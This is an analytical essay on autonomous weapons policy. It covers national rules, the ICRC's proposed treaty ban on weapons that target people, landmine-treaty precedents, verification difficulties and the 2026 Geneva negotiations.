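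Israel and South Korea are better known for the autonomous weapons they produce than for their rules on fielding them. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, as Just Security notes, but it targets objects rather than people. The assurances that humans would control the two South Korean sentry guns came from the manufacturers and concerned those particular machines, so they would not bind a different customer or a later government.

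Apart from the American exemptions, none of these public policies distinguishes between attacking people and attacking objects. Governments that limit autonomous attacks on soldiers do so by requiring some human involvement in every kind of attack.

### The distance between a rule and a setting

Most of these rules govern how an army uses a weapon, and the weapon may be capable of much more. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and follow targets by itself, and the company has advertised it as needing only an operator who watches and can step in. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. If so, armies are using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly work as an autonomous one.

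The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers any weapon with no mode in which the department intends it to act autonomously. A drone whose software could select soldiers might therefore avoid the senior review if its manual requires the operator always to select them. But a drone with an official autonomous mode needs approval even if nobody plans to use that mode.

Commanders may not modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a way that goes beyond the exemption, without the officials' approval. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings become "substantially" different. Loading software for finding infantry onto an approved tank-hunting drone would clearly require a new review. It is less clear whether an update that made the same drone accept blurrier images of tanks would count as substantial, although it could cause considerably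 more mistakes.

The only difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an operator-supervised one may be what happens when the operator does nothing. If a drone shows its operator a soldier on a screen and attacks only after the operator presses a button, it is semi-autonomous. If it attacks after five seconds unless the operator presses a button, it is operator-supervised. Both versions could have the same camera, software and screen. If the link fails, the first drone must not attack the soldier, while the second may attack because it has received no command to stop.

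A hard-pressed army has strong reasons to make that change. It could do so lawfully through a waiver in the United States or by revising an official position in Ukraine. A frontline unit could also make the change without permission if its soldiers had access to the setting. Ukraine's reported tests in Crimea and near Bakhmut suggest how far practice may depart from a stated position, though they may have been authorised exceptions. It is not publicly known whether the rule allows any.

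Engineers can slow this kind of change by building the software without the ability to select people. A unit that wanted that ability would then have to obtain and install a trained model, which takes longer than entering a password and involves more people who might object. Armies may be reluctant to accept the delay, because they are paying partly for the option of switching to autonomy when jamming starts.

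## The proposed treaty ban on weapons that target people

A government can waive or rewrite its own rules when a war goes badly. A treaty is harder to abandon, and it also restrains an enemy that has joined it.

### What the ICRC proposes

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would forbid two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest. One prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain what they will do. The other covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly. Under the plan as the ICRC now sets it out, armies could keep other autonomous weapons if they:

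- attacked only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars
- limited how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it makes
- used it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- made sure, as far as feasible, that a person could supervise it and switch it off

Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A drone without a radio link that hunts tanks could therefore remain legal if it searched an area empty of civilians and disabled itself when its time limit expired.

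The ban on unpredictable weapons could turn out to be broader than the ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC gives weapons that use machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Its main worry is software that keeps changing after activation, which does not describe a drone whose neural network was fixed before launch. But the drone's makers often cannot explain why the network labelled a particular bush as a tank. If the treaty required such an explanation, it would outlaw nearly every autonomous weapon that recognises targets by camera, including those that attack only vehicles. Armies might well object to that more strongly than to a ban on targeting people.

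### Why the line runs between people and objects

The ICRC's main legal argument for the ban is that a person's status can change between the weapon's activation and the attack, while a tank usually stays a lawful target. It also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine select a human being as a target, and argues that the law of war has often protected people from weapons that armies may still use against objects.

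States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and expanding bullets in 1899. They later banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. Armies kept explosive shells to use against armour and lasers to use against equipment. These precedents show that governments can accept different rules for weapons used against people and those used against objects, but most of them concern the injury a weapon causes rather than how its target is identified.

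The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions come closer. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter smaller explosives. The convention exempts some that contain fewer than ten of these explosives, on conditions that include each explosive being designed to detect and attack "a single target object". Legal commentators cited by the ICRC take "object" to suggest vehicles and equipment rather than people. Such an explosive selects its own target, so the states that joined the convention have already accepted a rule that permits autonomous attacks on objects.

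The ICRC also says that its proposed ban fits present practice, because armies use autonomous weapons against objects, and that it would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons that target people. The second argument is getting weaker, because sentry guns able to fire at people have existed for more than a decade and, if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the first deliberate attack on soldiers with an autonomous weapon took place in 2024.

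A fixed rule against these weapons also forbids some uses that carry little risk. It would ban an operator-supervised gun covering a fenced strip that no civilian can enter, because the gun targets people. The ICRC would answer, fairly, that soldiers can surrender inside a fence too, but an army could train the gun's operator to watch for surrenders. The better defence of a fixed rule is that a commander can follow it without calculating anything.

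### Scharre's narrower option

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre considered a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons as one of several alternatives to banning all fully autonomous weapons. A total ban would require armies to give up machines they may need against other fast machines. An anti-personnel ban would require much less, because a human operator has time to decide whether to attack a soldier on foot. It would also leave people under attack a way to escape, because a crew can abandon a tank but a person can't stop matching a target profile that describes a human being.

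His option is also narrower than the ICRC's plan, since on its own it would not limit autonomous weapons aimed at objects, such as the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

The proposed ban depends on armies not wanting these weapons very much, and the war in Ukraine has made them more attractive. It would still restrict armies less than a ban on all autonomous weapons, but accepting it would no longer be a small sacrifice.

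### A rule borrowed from landmines

The 1997 treaty, signed in Ottawa, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines designed for vehicles remain legal, even when they have a device that sets them off if somebody tries to lift them.

States reached this rule in stages. A protocol to the Conventional Weapons Convention restricted mines in 1980, and a stronger version in 1996 required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most governments decided that these precautions were not enough for mines set off by people, and banned them by treaty in 1997. The ICRC credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of victims.

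The comparison with mines supports the ICRC's wording better than it supports the urgency of a ban. Mines had been killing farmers and children for decades before governments acted, often long after the wars in which they were laid. A small drone may fly for an hour and then crash or explode. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is more dangerous than a mine in one way, because it searches for people, but so far there is no comparable record of civilian deaths to prompt governments to act.

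Lawyers have also argued for years about what "designed" means. Some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires or other sensitive fuses that a walking person can set off. The ICRC and some governments regard these as anti-personnel mines, whatever the manufacturer calls them. Other governments say a mine built for vehicles is an anti-vehicle mine. An autonomous weapon meant for trucks that keeps attacking people would raise the same dispute. One answer comes from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

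The Claymore, a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is a more encouraging precedent. Countries in the Mine Ban Treaty may use it if a soldier sets it off by hand, but not with a tripwire. The mine is the same in both cases, so these governments have already accepted a rule that depends on who or what triggers the weapon.

### Trucks, radios and a change of software

An autonomous drone designed to attack army trucks might strike one carrying twenty soldiers. The ban on targeting people would not apply, even if the army launched the drone mainly to kill soldiers, because the target profile describes a truck. Whether the attack was allowed would depend on the limits for other autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers among objects that are military by nature, and this category probably includes purpose-built army trucks, but not a requisitioned civilian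 pickup.

The treaty would thus let a drone attack ten soldiers inside a personnel carrier but not the same ten after they got out. This distinction is reasonable as a judgement about what a sensor can establish, though it makes no sense as a judgement about the value of the soldiers' lives. Even the attack on the carrier would have conditions. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, which existing law already forbids.

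Motorcycles are harder to classify, and soldiers in Ukraine often attack on them. A target profile for a moving motorcycle nominally describes a machine, but a moving motorcycle has a rider, whose body makes up much of the shape in the picture. The ICRC's draft would ban target profiles that "otherwise" represent people, which seems to cover a motorcycle with a rider. If a court disagreed, a drone using this profile would still break the rule about objects that are military by nature.

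The draft does not make clear whether the ban would cover a drone that homes in on handheld radios. Weapons that home in on air-defence radars attack objects, and the ICRC's plan would allow them within limits. A handheld radio is also an object, but somebody is holding it. The army using the drone could say that it wanted to silence the enemy's communications. A critic could reply that nobody sends a drone to destroy a cheap radio, and that the signal is a proxy for the soldier. Medics and rescue workers also carry radios, and the rule about military objects would protect people with ordinary commercial sets, but perhaps not a soldier with a military one. Negotiators could close the gap by treating any object that a person is wearing or carrying as part of the person.

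The most serious difficulty is a weapon that can be switched between targeting vehicles and targeting people by changing its software. If "designed" covered every weapon that could attack people autonomously after a small change, the ban might include many semi-autonomous drones already in use, because they can follow a human figure once a pilot has selected it. Few armies would accept that. If "designed" covered only the army's officially intended function, a government could join the treaty, buy 100,000 drones for use against vehicles, and keep the other software on a server until it needed it. A compromise would be to forbid armies to develop, test or store any software that lets a weapon select people without an operator, although this could be enforced only if someone discovered the software.

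### What inspectors could verify

Members of the mine treaty must declare and destroy their stockpiles, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Other governments can watch the destruction and count the crates. An inspector looking at a drone, however, would see the same camera, computer and explosive charge whether or not its software targets people. An army could let the inspector examine the software, then install a different version the next day. It would probably refuse the examination anyway, because an enemy who learned how the software recognises targets could work out how to deceive it.

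Wreckage has been more informative. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned how the drones worked from their missing antennas and an unencrypted memory. But such evidence is available only after an attack, and the victim's side usually collects it. The next model could also have an encrypted memory. A missing antenna is ambiguous too, since a drone flying to a fixed point on a map does not need one either.

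A treaty could instead require armies to record every autonomous attack, and treat the lack of a record as a breach. This would work for weapons that return or transmit data. But an explosive drone without a data link may destroy its own record when it hits something, so the rule would in effect restrict these drones, whose attacks are the hardest to investigate and which are among the weapons armies most want.

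Compliance would therefore rest mainly on military lawyers, on employees and soldiers willing to report violations, and on captured weapons. These checks are much weaker than the inspections for chemical weapons. However, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and armies have not fielded the weapons it forbids. The ICRC attributes the protocol's success to timing, because no army had to give up a weapon it was already using. Blinding lasers were also not very useful, and an army short of drone pilots might find autonomous weapons that target people much more tempting.

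### The withdrawals of 2025

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and by early 2026 all five had left. Each borders Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of the front in Ukraine. Their governments said the military threat had grown and they needed every means of defence available. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

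The five countries had accepted the ban on mines when an invasion seemed unlikely. Their departure suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would also be weakest where armies most want the weapons, along a border with a stronger neighbour that has not joined. But well over 150 countries stayed in the mine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

A country leaving the mine ban treaty has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which was already fighting, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension. The treaty also doesn't allow reservations, so Finland could not remain a member while keeping the right to lay mines if Russia attacked.

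Notice periods would give less protection with autonomous weapons than with mines. A country that has destroyed its mines has to make or buy new ones, which takes time and is hard to hide. A country that already owns camera-guided drones might need only a software update. Negotiators might therefore do better with a conditional promise. Many governments joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas on the understanding that it would lapse against an enemy who used gas first. A similar clause might have kept Finland or Poland inside a ban, though it would lead to an argument in every war about who had broken the ban first.

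### The case against a ban

Opponents of the ban say that existing law is enough. The US government largely prefers each state to impose its own controls under the law of war, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and countries that belong to Additional Protocol I must review every new weapon before they adopt it.

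The ICRC says its recommendations are grounded in existing rules, and that rigorous reviews should already lead armies to many of the same limits. It wants a treaty partly because governments disagree about what those rules require. The United States, for example, has a procedure for approving weapons that the ICRC thinks could hardly ever be used lawfully. A government that believed the law already ruled out attacks with such weapons would lose little by agreeing to an explicit ban. Resistance to a ban therefore suggests that some governments want to keep the option of using them, though others may fear vague wording.

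A second objection is that a ban would constrain only the states that obey it. Ukraine would have to give up weapons that Russia kept, and would have no reliable way to catch Russia cheating. The withdrawals from the mine treaty show that governments take this objection seriously, and the ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to renounce mines before their potential adversaries do. Still, a state that obeyed alone would lose less than this suggests, because the ICRC's plan would still let its army use piloted drones against infantry, semi-autonomous drones that follow a selected soldier, and autonomous weapons against armour.

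The third objection, that accurate machines could spare lives, is the strongest in principle. If autonomous weapons mistook fewer civilians for soldiers than people do, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, replies that promoters often make such claims for new weapons, and that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a reason to doubt the promoters, but it does not show how much of the devastation came from inaccurate weapons and how much from commanders' choices. Opponents of the ban have no better evidence, because nobody has fairly compared soldiers with machines. A ban that allowed tests on military ranges and required governments to reconsider it after ten years would make it possible to gather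 that evidence and act on it.

### Which governments want what

Support for a treaty is much broader than support for this particular ban, and the published totals measure different things. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. According to Edwards, Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. In October, a group of 50 countries called for a strict mandate to negotiate.

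| Position in November 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Proposed negotiations on a new protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Wanted a mixed or less definite instrument | France, Germany |
| Resisted binding rules | Russia, United States, Israel, United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye |

The last two rows come largely from Politico accounts summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats named all the countries in the last row except Russia, whose opposition was public. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A month earlier, both had been among the 50 countries that called for a strict mandate.

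None of these positions shows whether a government would forbid attacks on people. The draft text from the convention's expert group did not ban weapons that target people, although the ICRC's June paper could give a different impression. In it, the ICRC praises the draft as a framework based on a "two-tier" approach, then lists weapons that target humans among those the first tier would prohibit. That list describes what the ICRC wants, and the ICRC also asks states to strengthen the draft.

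The seven countries also left the matter open. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their proposal did not specify any prohibitions or restrictions. Negotiators would have built on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. This was probably a sensible tactic, since any specific ban would have given somebody a reason to refuse talks. But even if the proposal had fully succeeded in November, negotiators would only have begun to argue about targeting people.

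### One week in Geneva

The Conventional Weapons Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. One advantage of this rule is that any text adopted under it has the consent of the countries that make the weapons, as the protocol on blinding lasers did. But it also lets a single government block a treaty indefinitely without persuading any other.

The seven countries wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, instead proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

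The review conference, which meets every few years to decide the convention's future work, opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked its agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Delegates carried on in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

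A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

| Time | Wording of the task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
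| Friday night | Produce "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened in private. News agencies confirm the outcome. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

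The expert group now has to report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the group has to agree on it by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each veto it at every stage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

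The word "elaborate" matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" does more damage to the ICRC's plan, because without those words a government can argue that the group's task is only to restate existing law, which would leave no room for a new ban on targeting people.

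### Leaving the consensus behind

Governments that want a ban could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto and important questions are decided by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and 163 countries voted for another at the United Nations on 29 October 2026. That many votes would be more than enough to open treaty negotiations if all 163 governments wanted them, but voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty.

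The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to three. The United States, however, voted for that treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also originated in the Assembly, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A group of governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as Canada and others did on landmines after the 1996 protocol disappointed them. Løvold thinks states serious about the matter will now have to go elsewhere, and some former military officials told Reuters that governments should be prepared to consider doing so.

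Neither route can bind a country that does not join. A treaty made without Russia and the United States could include the ICRC's full ban, and might still influence them indirectly. The United States never joined the mine treaty but sharply limited its use of anti-personnel mines for decades, partly because of pressure from allies that had joined. It then sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024. US allies would face the harder choice this time, because a country such as Poland would have to decide whether to deny its own army a weapon that Russia and the United States, its main protector, might keep.
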